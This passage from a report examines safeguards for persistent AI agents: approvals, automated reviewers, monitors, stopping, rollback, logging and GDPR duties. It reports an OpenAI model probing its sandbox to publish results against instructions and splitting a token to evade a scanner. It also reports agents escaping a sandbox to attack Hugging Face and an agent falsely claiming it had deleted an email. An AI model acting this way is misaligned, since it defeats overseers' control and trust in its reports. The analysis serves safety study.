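|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only background research | Whether an idle dot may change anything | OpenAI's limits on its tools | The dot can still read hostile text, which may affect later work |
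| Custom Rules | How the owner wants the dot to act | OpenAI's software; how much a model has to interpret is unknown | The rule is vague, or the dot misapplies it |
| Separate check (auto-review) | Whether a proposed action may go ahead | An automated reviewer | It misjudges the action or never sees it |
| Owner's approval | Whether she wants this message or booking | The owner | She approves without reading or understanding it |
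| ChatGPT Wallet | Whether a purchase may go through | The owner, by Face ID or fingerprint | She approves the wrong item |

#### Rules and permissions

Tom's Guide warns that giving a dot a privacy instruction is not the same as restricting its access. The permissions on a connection determine what the outside service will accept, whatever the owner has told the agent. An owner might tell the dot never to send email without her approval, but its Gmail connection may still allow sending. If the dot misunderstands the rule, or a hostile email persuades it that she has already approved, it could send a message anyway. With a read-only connection, Gmail would block the message.

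Rules are better for preferences that can't be set in a permission menu. Tom's Guide suggests telling the dot that a budget is a spending limit, not an authorisation to buy, and that approval of one message doesn't cover the next. The owner should use permissions to block anything that must never happen, and rules to explain how she wants everything else done.

Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that its defences against malicious instructions reduce the risk of an unwanted action "but they do not eliminate it".

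#### The automated check

The most detailed figures for an automated check of this kind come from Codex, where OpenAI introduced one in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Codex can freely read files, edit a permitted folder and run local commands inside its sandbox. When an action would go beyond the sandbox, such as connecting to a network, a second agent decides whether to allow it, based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effect.

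OpenAI separated the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is meant to complete the task and may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to judge the request. When it refuses, it gives a reason, and after more than half of refusals Codex finds another acceptable way to continue. After repeated refusals, the software ends the run.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The older system would have interrupted somebody for each of the other 720. The reviewer instead approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

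OpenAI tested the reviewer on artificial examples of dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 99.3% of the examples in which hostile text was meant to make Codex run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included other harms, such as destructive deletions, the figure fell to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases were not very serious. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent went too far without any attacker involved, for example by weakening a security setting.

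Even 99.3% may be too low for an agent that keeps a hostile instruction in its memory. Suppose the instruction leads to one attempted theft a day for 90 days, and the reviewer stops each attempt with a probability of 99.3%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.993⁹⁰ ≈ 47%

The reviewer would probably treat identical attempts alike, so the real risk could be much lower. But if the attacker has found wording that misleads the reviewer, the theft could succeed on the first day. OpenAI's own testers were able to mislead it in some cases, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system to offer guarantees. The reviewer also checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would not check a false note that the agent saves inside the sandbox.

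The Codex reviewer used GPT-5.4 and judged computer commands rather than emails to landlords. The figures are good evidence that an automated reviewer can stop most harmful actions, but they don't measure how often the check on dots fails.

#### Purchases

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026 for some American subscribers, requires the owner to approve every purchase. Perez reports in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that the owner can review the items, the total and the card before confirming with Face ID or a fingerprint. The wallet pays with a token that substitutes for the card details, so neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card number.

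The fingerprint shows that the owner approved the purchase, but she may not have noticed what was in it. In *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments*, Myle gives wrong quantities and unwanted substitutions as examples of errors, and notes that the launch materials don't fully explain how refunds for an agent's mistakes work. If the owner asks for a washing machine and the dot chooses one that is 5 cm too wide for her kitchen, the total and the card will both look correct. The record of her approval could make it harder for her to argue that she didn't want that machine.

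Tom's Guide notes that the dot can also pay outside the wallet, with approval, by using a card already saved on a shop's website. OpenAI's rule that the dot should ask still applies, but the owner may not get the wallet's fingerprint check or its payment token. Removing her saved cards from shops she rarely uses would prevent such payments there.

OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, the type of product or the time period. This would turn the approval of one purchase into a standing permission to spend. A limit of £50 a month on cat food would be convenient and cap the possible loss. If the £50 limit applied to each purchase instead, with no monthly total, an agent that repeated the same mistake every day could spend £1,500 in 30 days.

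#### Muse

Meta's Muse has similar controls for the most obvious risks. Meta says Muse asks before it sends an email or spends money, and Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) likens its purchase checks to those of ChatGPT Wallet. 1Password says it hides passwords from both Muse and dots. The two products therefore rely on their users at much the same points, before a message is sent or a payment is made. To compare the automated protections behind these approvals, users would need to know how many harmful actions each company's software stops.

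### Do people read what they approve?

Approvals are useful only if people consider each request, and evidence from Codex suggests that many users try to avoid them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write, since Python is a general programming language. One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with approvals switched off. These users worked at the company that makes the agent, so a lack of information probably doesn't fully explain their choices.

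People receive many requests and need to refuse few of them, which helps to explain their behaviour. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take a person four hours. If the automated reviewer judged them correctly, only seven, or about one in a hundred, should have been refused. After approving a few dozen harmless requests, a person has good reason to expect that the next will be harmless too.

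Trębacz and colleagues also say that users approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing. They don't report how often this happens, and they were presenting a product meant to replace such approvals. The overly broad rules are stronger evidence, because OpenAI found them in its own records.

A dot's owner may be better at judging approval requests than a programmer facing a list of commands. She can tell whether an email to a landlord is polite and whether Thursday at five suits her. But she can judge a request to "confirm the viewing" much better if it shows the exact message, the recipient's address and any attachments. Tom's Guide recommends telling the dot to get approval for the exact wording and recipients, and OpenAI could make every request to send something include both as standard.

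### Whom agents obey

The owner's approval protects her only if the agent can tell her apart from other people. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that many people could contact. The agents spent two weeks on a live server on Discord, a group chat service, and each had an email account, persistent files and an unrestricted command line. Twenty AI researchers talked to them, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses.

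The setup resembled the persistent agents now on sale. According to Radware's *A CTI Perspective on "Agents of Chaos" Research*, the agents used models such as Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, had 20 gigabytes of persistent storage and could schedule background work. People could return the next day and the agents would still have whatever they had saved, whereas a typical safety test scores one answer to one prompt.

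Shapira and colleagues report ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour. The failures included agents carrying out requests from people who were not their owners and disclosing sensitive information. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes one of these cases, in which the agent destroyed its own email program and said the problem was fixed. Removing an email program doesn't normally delete the messages on the provider's server, so an owner who relied on the agent's report could have believed that the confidential email was gone.

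The researchers had told the agents to be helpful to any researcher who asked, so an agent that obeyed a stranger was partly following its instructions. A dot has one owner, so it should have less reason to obey strangers. The study is more relevant to an agent that serves a whole team, because its job includes helping colleagues and it has to work out which of them may see the payroll.

The ten vulnerabilities and six safe behaviours also don't amount to a failure rate of ten in 16, because some of the researchers were deliberately looking for failures. The study covered six agents over two weeks, so one unusual conversation could add an item to either list. Because the agents had an unrestricted command line, the study can't show whether a separate check like OpenAI's would have stopped the same actions. It does show that such failures can happen when agents keep their state and deal with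 several people. Estimating how common they are would take a larger experiment, with the same requests repeated many times under different controls.

### An identity for the agent

When a personal agent works in its owner's accounts, others often can't tell which of them acted. If the agent withdraws its owner's rental application, for example, the lettings site records that the owner withdrew it. Giving the agent its own account and credentials makes the record clearer, and the owner can limit or close that account without affecting their own.

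1Password describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on their main laptop, then became alarmed at how much it could reach. The customer moved it to a separate Mac mini and gave it its own email address and 1Password account, as if it were a new employee. 1Password argues that the usual consent screen, where a user approves a list of permissions once, is a poor fit for agents. The company sells the kind of account it recommends, but the argument is sound, because an agent can use a permission for purposes the user didn't foresee when approving it.

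OpenAI offers organisations something similar. *Introducing dots* announces specialist dots and their arrival in Microsoft Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing a company's agents. If a company's invoice-checking dot works through an employee's account, it may also be able to read her private messages, and it may stop working when she leaves. With its own identity, the dot could have access to only the invoices folder, and an administrator could withdraw that access in one place.

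Agents can also identify themselves to websites. The AI Agent Index notes that the ChatGPT agent of 2025 added a cryptographic signature to every web request so that sites could verify its origin. A lettings site could use such signatures to let agents search adverts but not withdraw applications, which would solve much of the problem with giving them the owner's full powers. The site could also use the signatures to block agents altogether. Engadget reports that Delta, United Airlines and Amazon already ban agents from making purchases. As more sites restrict agents in this way, developers have less reason to identify their agents openly.

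A separate identity doesn't make the agent harder to deceive. If the specialist dot acts on a hostile invoice and changes a supplier's bank details, the company will know which agent did it and can limit what else that agent could reach, but the payment may already have gone to the wrong account. The dot still has to decide which coworkers can give it instructions, the problem Shapira and colleagues observed on Discord.

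For the user in Leeds, a separate identity would help with only part of the work. She could forward landlords' messages to the agent's own address, so it would see those messages and not her whole mailbox. But the agent would miss any message she forgot to forward, and anyone who learned the address could write to it directly.

### Rules outside the agent's machine

A rule stored on the agent's own computer is only as safe as that computer. An agent with full control of the machine could change the rule, either by mistake or because it followed instructions in a hostile file. A rule that the provider enforces from outside the computer, for example in the network, doesn't have this weakness.

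OpenAI uses a strict version in its own research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines around the work, and network barriers that cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to get out. OpenAI strengthened this system after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

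A dot can't work without the internet, so its outer rules have to be looser. OpenAI could let the owner restrict her dot to Gmail and three lettings sites. The dot then couldn't reach the attacker's page in the earlier example, even if it had followed the hidden instruction and put her salary in the address. The owner could set up this restriction in a minute, and it would be a strong protection for a narrow task, but it would be a nuisance for a dot that is supposed to search the whole web for flats.

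Even the narrow version allows connections to Gmail. An attacker who can no longer receive her payslip through a web page can ask the dot to email it, and a rule that checks only for a connection to Gmail can't distinguish that message from a reply to a landlord. To stop it, the automated reviewer or the owner herself again has to read the message and judge whether she would want to send it.

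## Monitoring and stopping an agent that works unattended

An approval request shows the owner a single action, but a persistent agent works for weeks, mostly while she is doing something else. Suppose the dot in Leeds takes 400 steps each weekday, counting every page it opens, file it saves and box it fills in. After three weeks it has taken 6,000 steps. At five seconds a step, she would need more than eight hours to read the list, which would defeat the purpose of having the dot look for a flat for her.

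The cause of a problem may also be much earlier in the list. The £1,100 limit in the flat-hunting script, for example, dated from the first week but caused no trouble until the user's budget rose on day 15.

### Harm made of acceptable steps

Steps that are each acceptable sometimes cause harm in combination. This invented sequence from the flat search involves no attacker and no broken rule.

| Day | What happens | Why nobody objects |
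|---|---|---|
| 8 | The user connects Google Drive, and the dot creates a folder there for its spreadsheet and floor plans | She asked for it |
| 9 | With her approval, the dot lets anyone who has the link read the folder, and she posts the link in a group chat with 30 friends | The folder contains only adverts |
| 12 | A letting agency wants a full application, so the dot collects her payslips from her email and saves them on its own disk | She asked for the application |
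| 17 | The dot copies its files to the Drive folder as a backup | It is saving her own files in her own Drive |

From day 17, thirty people can read her payslips. If the payslips had been in the folder on day 9, the request to share it would have looked risky, and she would probably have refused. But the folder was already shared when the payslips were added, so the step that exposes them only saves a file. An automated reviewer that checks the request to copy files without information about the link has no good reason to stop it.

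A monitor that reads the whole sequence could connect day 9 with day 17 if the record of day 9 is still in its input. But a monitor built on a language model also has a limited context window, so after a few weeks it may depend on summaries, which can lose the detail about the link. Inspecting only the current state takes less computation. A nightly scan for payslips in shared folders would find this problem without a record of how it arose, but somebody has to think of each such scan in advance.

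Agents that can write to the same storage could split a sequence of actions between them, so that no single agent's record shows the whole sequence. OpenAI now tests whether agents it intends to keep separate in its research systems can communicate.

### What the owner can see

Watching the dot work on its cloud computer can help an owner find out why a form keeps failing. But to see the dot copying the files on day 17, the owner would have had to look during the few seconds it took.

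The dot also sends progress messages and asks questions when something is unclear, according to the Russian technology site Megaobzor's *OpenAI представила ИИ-агентов Dots на базе GPT-6 Astra*. In one example, a developer asks a dot to update an app and gets back a video of the changes. The video is better evidence than a message because she can see whether the app works. The dot writes the messages itself, so if it has misunderstood the task, its messages may repeat the mistake. The agent on Discord that destroyed its own email program reported that it had fixed the problem.

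OpenAI added the activity view in December 2026, and the owner opens it by tapping her dot's profile. OpenAI says it shows the dot's current tasks, background tasks and recent results across ChatGPT, Slack and text messages. Having everything in one place matters because she may have started one task in Slack and another by text, then forgotten both. A list of tasks is also far easier to read than 6,000 steps. However, the list could fairly summarize day 17 as "backed up the flat-search files", which would give her no reason to worry.

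Muse offers a more detailed record. According to Meta (2026), it shows people an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. Seeing planned actions is especially useful because the user can still prevent them. Such a trail of the flat search would contain both the shared link and the copied payslips, but about 2,400 steps apart, so it would help someone who already suspected a leak much more than someone checking that all was well.

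Owners may also have fewer chances to notice a problem. OpenAI says it has made dots less likely to ask for permission the owner has already given. This is a sensible response to people who approve requests without reading them, but each request also let owners see what their dot was doing. With fewer requests, they depend more on the automated checks.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had already found through internal use that checks on single actions were not enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of employees access to the model and monitored what happened.

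In one case, the model found an improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, under which entrants submit results publicly on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked public submission, and earlier models had given up at that point. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the result.

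In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted correct but private solutions to its problem, and tried to get them from the server that graded the answers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them again only when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole string. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

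The scanner missed the token because it looked for it in one place, and the token had been split. A monitor with access to the model's reasoning and the earlier refusal could easily have caught this. That is a reason for optimism about monitoring whole sequences, though it depends on models continuing to state such intentions. OpenAI says it tests for this property, which it calls monitorability, during training and before deployment.

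OpenAI paused access to the model after these incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model further, partly because it had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. That weakness would matter in Leeds, where the user told the dot only once, on day 1, to ask before contacting anyone.

OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the model's entire sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and lets the session continue if the alarm was false. Auto-review, by contrast, decides on one request at a time.

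To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. In July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The result is encouraging but hard to quantify, because OpenAI gives neither the number of replays nor the share of actions caught. It also built the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle new kinds of failure. One of the misses is also less reassuring than its label suggests. With several programs stuck, the model ran a command to end every process it had permission to end. The harm was low because the command timed out before it took effect, not because the monitor stopped it.

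### What providers monitor in the products

TechRadar reported at the launch that OpenAI's safeguards for dots should be able to pause or stop the work. In November OpenAI said it monitors frontier models across most of its internal and external deployment settings. This probably includes dots, but neither statement shows that dots have the kind of whole-sequence monitor that OpenAI built for its employees.

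According to Meta, a second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is kept separate from it at the system level. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. Axios reports that the Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval.

The separation is valuable because a hostile web page that misleads Muse does not automatically mislead the Sentinel too. An internet gate also covers many harms, including stolen payslips, unwanted purchases and rude emails. It covers less of what happens on the machine. If Muse overwrote the only copy of a spreadsheet on its own disk, nothing would leave the machine for the Sentinel to approve. In the sequence above, the copy to Google Drive would reach the gate, but the Sentinel could recognise the danger only if it had information about the link from day 9.

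#### Error rates

Meta's launch announcement gives no error rates for the Sentinel. OpenAI's December announcement gives none for the checks on dots and refers readers to a separate system card for how it tests them. Any rates from the launch would need updating, since Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents on its $20 per month Plus tier* (2026) reports that dots can now run on GPT-6.1 Terra as well as GPT-6 Astra.

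OpenAI did publish figures for the prompt injection monitor in Operator, its early browser agent, which the security company ControlPlane cites from Operator's system card. On a test set of 77 attacks, the monitor's recall (the share of attacks it catches) was 79% at first and 99% after improvements, with a precision (the share of its alarms that are real) of 90%.

Precision in such a test is a poor guide to ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer. Suppose a provider monitors a million sessions a day and 100 of them go badly wrong. If the monitor catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, it raises 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision is

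99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

These numbers are invented, but anyone looking for rare events faces this difficulty. A provider can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor then misses more of the 100. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version of its safeguards for the long-running model conservative, and has since been tuning them to interrupt people less.

#### Speed

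The best published evidence on speed comes from OpenAI's research systems, where it trains and tests models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of what it monitors.

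OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a live incident in September, a model in training reached the internet through a badly configured DNS service, which looks up the addresses of websites. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

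Half an hour was plenty of time in the replay because the attack was slow, but a dot can email a payslip in a few seconds. Only a check before the action can prevent that kind of harm. A slower monitor is useful when an agent makes the same mistake every morning or works towards something over several days. A persistent agent needs both, and the extra 20% would be a considerable cost for a provider selling an always-on agent for $20 a month.

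### Four kinds of stopping

On day 19, a friend tells the user in Leeds that he can read her payslips, and she wants to stop the dot. That could mean pausing new work, ending its tasks, withdrawing its access or deleting what it has stored. None of these alone removes everything.

| Action | What it stops or removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing new work | The dot starts nothing new | Tasks already running, the schedule, all access and all stored state |
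| Ending running and scheduled tasks | The current work and the daily search | Half-finished work, app connections, sign-ins, memory and files |
| Withdrawing access | The dot's use of her email, Drive and lettings accounts | Everything it has already copied, along with its notes |
| Removing stored state | The dot's memories, files and browser cookies, if the removal covers all of them | Sent emails, shared links, app connections held by her account, and ChatGPT's separate chats and files |

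None of the four disables the link. She has to change the folder's sharing setting in Google Drive, and a friend may already have downloaded the files. OpenAI had the same problem when its model published a result on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries in the contest cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

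#### Pausing and ending tasks

When the owner isn't sure what has happened, pausing the agent is the best first step because it destroys nothing. The pause has to block everything that can start the agent. OpenAI says that since September, some ChatGPT plugins have been able to start an automation when something changes in a connected app. If a pause stopped only scheduled tasks, an incoming email could restart the agent.

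Stopping a task partway through can cause problems. If the dot has written to four of eight landlords to cancel a user's viewings, the other four still expect her on Thursday. She needs to see which messages were sent, so a stop button is much more useful beside a list of completed steps.

A provider can stop an agent more forcefully by cutting off its model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November for its research work. Every job has an ID, and each time a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses all its later requests. A cache that handles the large number of checks can delay the refusals by up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job's requests go through.

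The agent can't use persuasion or code to get around this kind of stop, because it can't choose a next step without the model. But a persistent machine may contain programs that don't need the model. The script that collects listings every morning would keep running after OpenAI cut off the dot, unless OpenAI also suspended the virtual machine. Raj reports that OpenAI's systems for serving customers already have ways to take down a model, but that is a broad response to a problem with one person's dot.

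#### Withdrawing access and removing state

The owner should end the dot's tasks before she disconnects its apps. OpenAI's long-running model tried other routes when it met some blocks, and a dot that loses its Drive connection halfway through a job might try to deliver the files another way. Access that ends automatically would be better still. Axios reports that users can limit a permission for Muse to one task, service, transaction or period of time. A three-week permission for the flat search would expire even if no one remembered to revoke it.

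Removing an agent's state should come last, because the state includes evidence of what went wrong. It is also a drastic step with dots, because the owner has to delete her dot entirely to clear the context it has retained, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users of its $20 per month Plus tier*. Deleting the dot may be the same operation that the press described as a reset in September. It doesn't delete the chats, files or memories that ChatGPT has saved separately. The owner can ask the dot not to use a certain piece of information, but the information remains stored and she relies on the dot to comply.

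### Rollback

If OpenAI kept snapshots of the dot's computer, restoring the one from day 16 would keep the spreadsheet, the floor plans and two weeks of notes, but remove the dot's record of the backup. The payslips would still be in the Drive folder, because Google stores that folder separately. Worse, without a record of the first backup, the dot would make another copy if the same task ran again.

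Rollback can also undo a deletion. If the user told the dot on day 14 to delete a letter from her doctor, restoring a snapshot from day 13 brings the letter back. Rollback can also restore a sign-in. Clearing a website's cookie removes the browser's copy but doesn't necessarily end the session on the website, so a restored cookie may work again. Signing out on the website itself is safer, because the site should then refuse the old cookie.

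A provider could keep a list of everything the owner has deleted or withdrawn, store it away from the machine, and apply it again after each restoration. OpenAI's December announcement lists deleting tasks among the owner's controls, but does not list a way to return a dot's machine to an earlier date.

### Logs and the right to delete

Choosing the right snapshot to restore requires a log, a dated record of what the agent did. Like the provider's outer rules, the log should be kept outside the agent's machine, so that the agent can't change it and rolling back the machine doesn't erase its latest entries. OpenAI could test its new monitoring against the Hugging Face attack only because it had recorded the attack in detail.

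A useful log also stores personal data. If it includes the contents of every file and message, it keeps the payslips, the doctor's letter and the landlord's remark about his divorce even after the user has deleted everything she can see. But if the provider deletes the log too, it destroys evidence she may need. Suppose she signs her lease on day 22 and deletes the dot and her chats, and on day 60 somebody applies for a loan in her name. OpenAI's usual 30-day period for deleted chats has passed, so she may be unable to show that the dot copied the payslips into a shared folder, which could matter in a dispute over who is legally responsible.

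Part of the conflict disappears if the log records events without their contents. An entry could record that on day 17 the dot copied a certain file to a certain folder, and identify the file by a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from its contents. Anyone who still has the payslip can recalculate the code to confirm that it was the same file, but nobody can read her salary from the code. The hash should cover the whole document, because if it covered only the salary, an attacker could calculate the codes for every plausible salary and look for a match.

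Such a log would be enough to trace the payslips, but it would be much less useful for investigating a prompt injection, where investigators need the exact words that misled the agent. A provider could therefore keep full contents for a short time, and for longer only when a monitor has raised an alarm or the owner has reported a problem. When the owner deletes a dot, the provider could also let her download the log first.

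### Who should watch

A provider's monitor works while the owner is asleep, and it can find patterns that no single owner can. If a hostile lettings advert reaches 500 dots, each owner sees at most one odd recommendation, while the provider may see 500 alarms that involve the same web address. The provider can also catch owners who misuse an agent, for example by having it write to hundreds of landlords in the names of invented tenants, which nobody else is well placed to notice early.

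But the provider can do this only by watching a private workspace. The dot's computer contains the user's personal papers, and the dot's notes may include guesses about the user's health. People who know that a company's software reads all this may avoid using the agent where they most need help. False alarms make the intrusion worse. With the invented rates above, about ten harmless sessions are flagged for each harmful one, so employees who investigate every alarm would read the papers of ten people who did nothing wrong for each harmful session.

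Records from monitoring could also serve other purposes. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or the data on a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems, but Axios reports that the company can use people's queries to its models unless they opt out. A user who accepts monitoring for safety hasn't agreed to let the provider train on the monitored data.

Meta plans a version of Muse, called Muse Confidential VM, in which only the user would hold the key to the whole machine and Meta couldn't see the data or conversations. It aimed to release this version by the end of 2026. The Sentinel already runs on the user's machine, so in principle it could keep checking actions there without reporting their contents to anyone. The user would keep much of the protection, but Meta could no longer compare alarms across users and would find it harder to learn what the Sentinel had missed.

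Another possible compromise is to alert the user of the session first, as OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model does. The woman in Leeds can tell in a few seconds whether she meant to share her payslips, and no stranger has to read them. This fails with the man who writes to landlords as invented tenants, because the alert would go to him.

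## The laws that apply in Europe and elsewhere

Suppose a woman in Dublin runs the same flat search as the user in Leeds and gives her agent the same access to her email and calendar. EU law applies to her agent, but it has no separate rules for persistent agents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the data the agent keeps about her and the people who write to her. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act apply to the agent's provider in different ways, and a new directive on defective products covers some of the harm the agent might cause.

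Two regulators published papers on agents and data protection in early 2026. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued its report on 8 January, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO Tech Futures report* (2026). The report is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published the more detailed paper, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It addresses organisations that use agents and excludes home use, but much of its material on memory applies equally to a company that sells agents to the public.

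### Controller and processor

The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, the party that decides why and how personal data are used. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions.

OpenAI's European privacy policy names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the data controller, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The woman in Dublin has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means for that activity. So if her agent saves a note about a landlord's divorce, the landlord has rights against OpenAI but not against her.

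The exemption also doesn't cover using a dot for work. The early tester whose dot found an unbilled article was using the dot for his business. If he lived in Dublin, he would probably be a controller for what the dot did with his clients' details, even on a personal account.

In an employer's workspace, the employer is normally the controller. When a company supplies the whole agent and handles personal data for the customer's purposes, the AEPD treats it as a processor. If the supplier also uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use.

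| Question | Personal account | Employer's workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the controller? | OpenAI Ireland | The employer |
| What is OpenAI's role in ordinary tasks? | Controller | Processor |
| Who must answer a request from someone mentioned in an email? | OpenAI | The employer, with OpenAI's help |
| Who must assess the risks to people's rights? | OpenAI | The employer |

Outside services complicate this division. In the AEPD's examples, a website that supplies opening hours without learning who asked has no role under data protection law. A translation service that receives a customer's letter is a processor, and an insurer that receives a patient's bill is a controller in its own right. The AEPD expects the employer to document these flows and each party's role. This is manageable if an agent uses five approved services, but much harder if it picks new websites as it works. Employers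 therefore have a good legal reason to restrict which websites and services an agent can use.

### Reading and remembering the mail

OpenAI needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. For the user's own data, the obvious basis is her contract with OpenAI, because an agent can't find flat viewing times in her email without reading it. But this basis covers only what the service needs. If the flat search would work without a lasting profile of her tastes, OpenAI would find it harder to justify the profile on this basis and might have to ask for her consent.

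The landlord has no contract with OpenAI and nobody has asked for his consent, so the most plausible remaining legal basis for keeping notes about him is *legitimate interests*. The purpose must be clearly identified, the processing must be necessary for it, and the landlord's own interests must not outweigh it. A note that he wants to let the flat quickly would probably pass while the user is still looking for a flat. A note about his divorce is less necessary and more intrusive, and he had no reason to expect an AI company to keep it. Once the user has signed a lease on another flat, the argument for keeping either note is very weak.

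The GDPR also requires purposes to be specific. The ICO warns that companies may set purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. "Helping the user with whatever comes up" accurately describes what a dot does but would justify keeping almost anything. "Finding a flat" is much more specific. OpenAI could attach a purpose like this to each memory and load the memory only for related tasks. The AEPD describes designs that range from one large store to separate memories for each purpose, case and user. In its example, an agent shouldn't be able to use credentials supplied for one purpose when a different task requires a login.

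The GDPR lets a controller keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, though it sets no number of days. When the search ends on day 22, the notes on dozens of landlords should therefore be deleted. There is a stronger case for keeping the user's own preferences, since she may want them the next time she moves and can delete them if she doesn't. The AEPD recommends strict retention periods and warns against memory that keeps unnecessary data by default. Keeping everything until the user resets her dot is hard to reconcile with the GDPR or the AEPD's advice.

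If the dot clicks "Accept all" on a lettings site's cookie banner, it isn't clear that the user has consented. The AEPD warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf by mistake or because somebody attacked it, and wants controls on this. It would be safest for a dot to refuse optional cookies unless its user has chosen otherwise.

### Sensitive facts and guesses

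Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a listed exception applies, and a contract is not one of those exceptions. To use data about the user's own asthma, OpenAI would normally rely on her explicit consent, which must cover the use of health data and not just the app in general.

An agent's guesses can also count as sensitive data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. If an agent combines a clinic's address with a question about nurseries and saves "planning to start a family", it has probably created health data without asking for consent. The ICO lists unintended use or inference of sensitive data among the new risks of agents.

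Other people's health data is a harder problem because the user can't consent on behalf of her mother, whose test results are in the mailbox, and OpenAI has no practical way to ask the mother. A sensible rule would let the agent read the message when the user asks about it but not save sensitive facts about other people. This would occasionally be inconvenient, since the agent couldn't save the friend's nut allergy, for example. Article 9, interpreted strictly, might still prohibit the agent from even reading the message.

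### Access and erasure

A dot's owner can't view its individual memories in the product, but Article 15 of the GDPR gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, including what OpenAI has inferred about her. The company normally has a month to reply. She can also demand that it correct a wrong inference or, under Article 17, erase data it no longer needs. Because these rights apply to particular pieces of data, OpenAI can't answer a valid request to erase one memory by telling her to reset the whole dot, even if a reset is the only option the product offers.

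The AEPD says companies must design an agent's memory from the start so that people can exercise these rights. It says the same of activity logs, because they may contain the user's instructions and details about people unconnected to the task. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. An exception might cover a record of who opened a shared folder, but that wouldn't justify keeping every email the agent had read.

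In practice, the landlord can make little use of these rights. The GDPR generally requires a company that obtains someone's data from another source to tell that person within a month, but makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. OpenAI would probably rely on the exception, so he may never learn that the note exists. If he does ask about his data, OpenAI doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify him, and searching thousands of private memories for "landlord divorcing" would intrude on many other people.

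### Automated decisions and impact assessments

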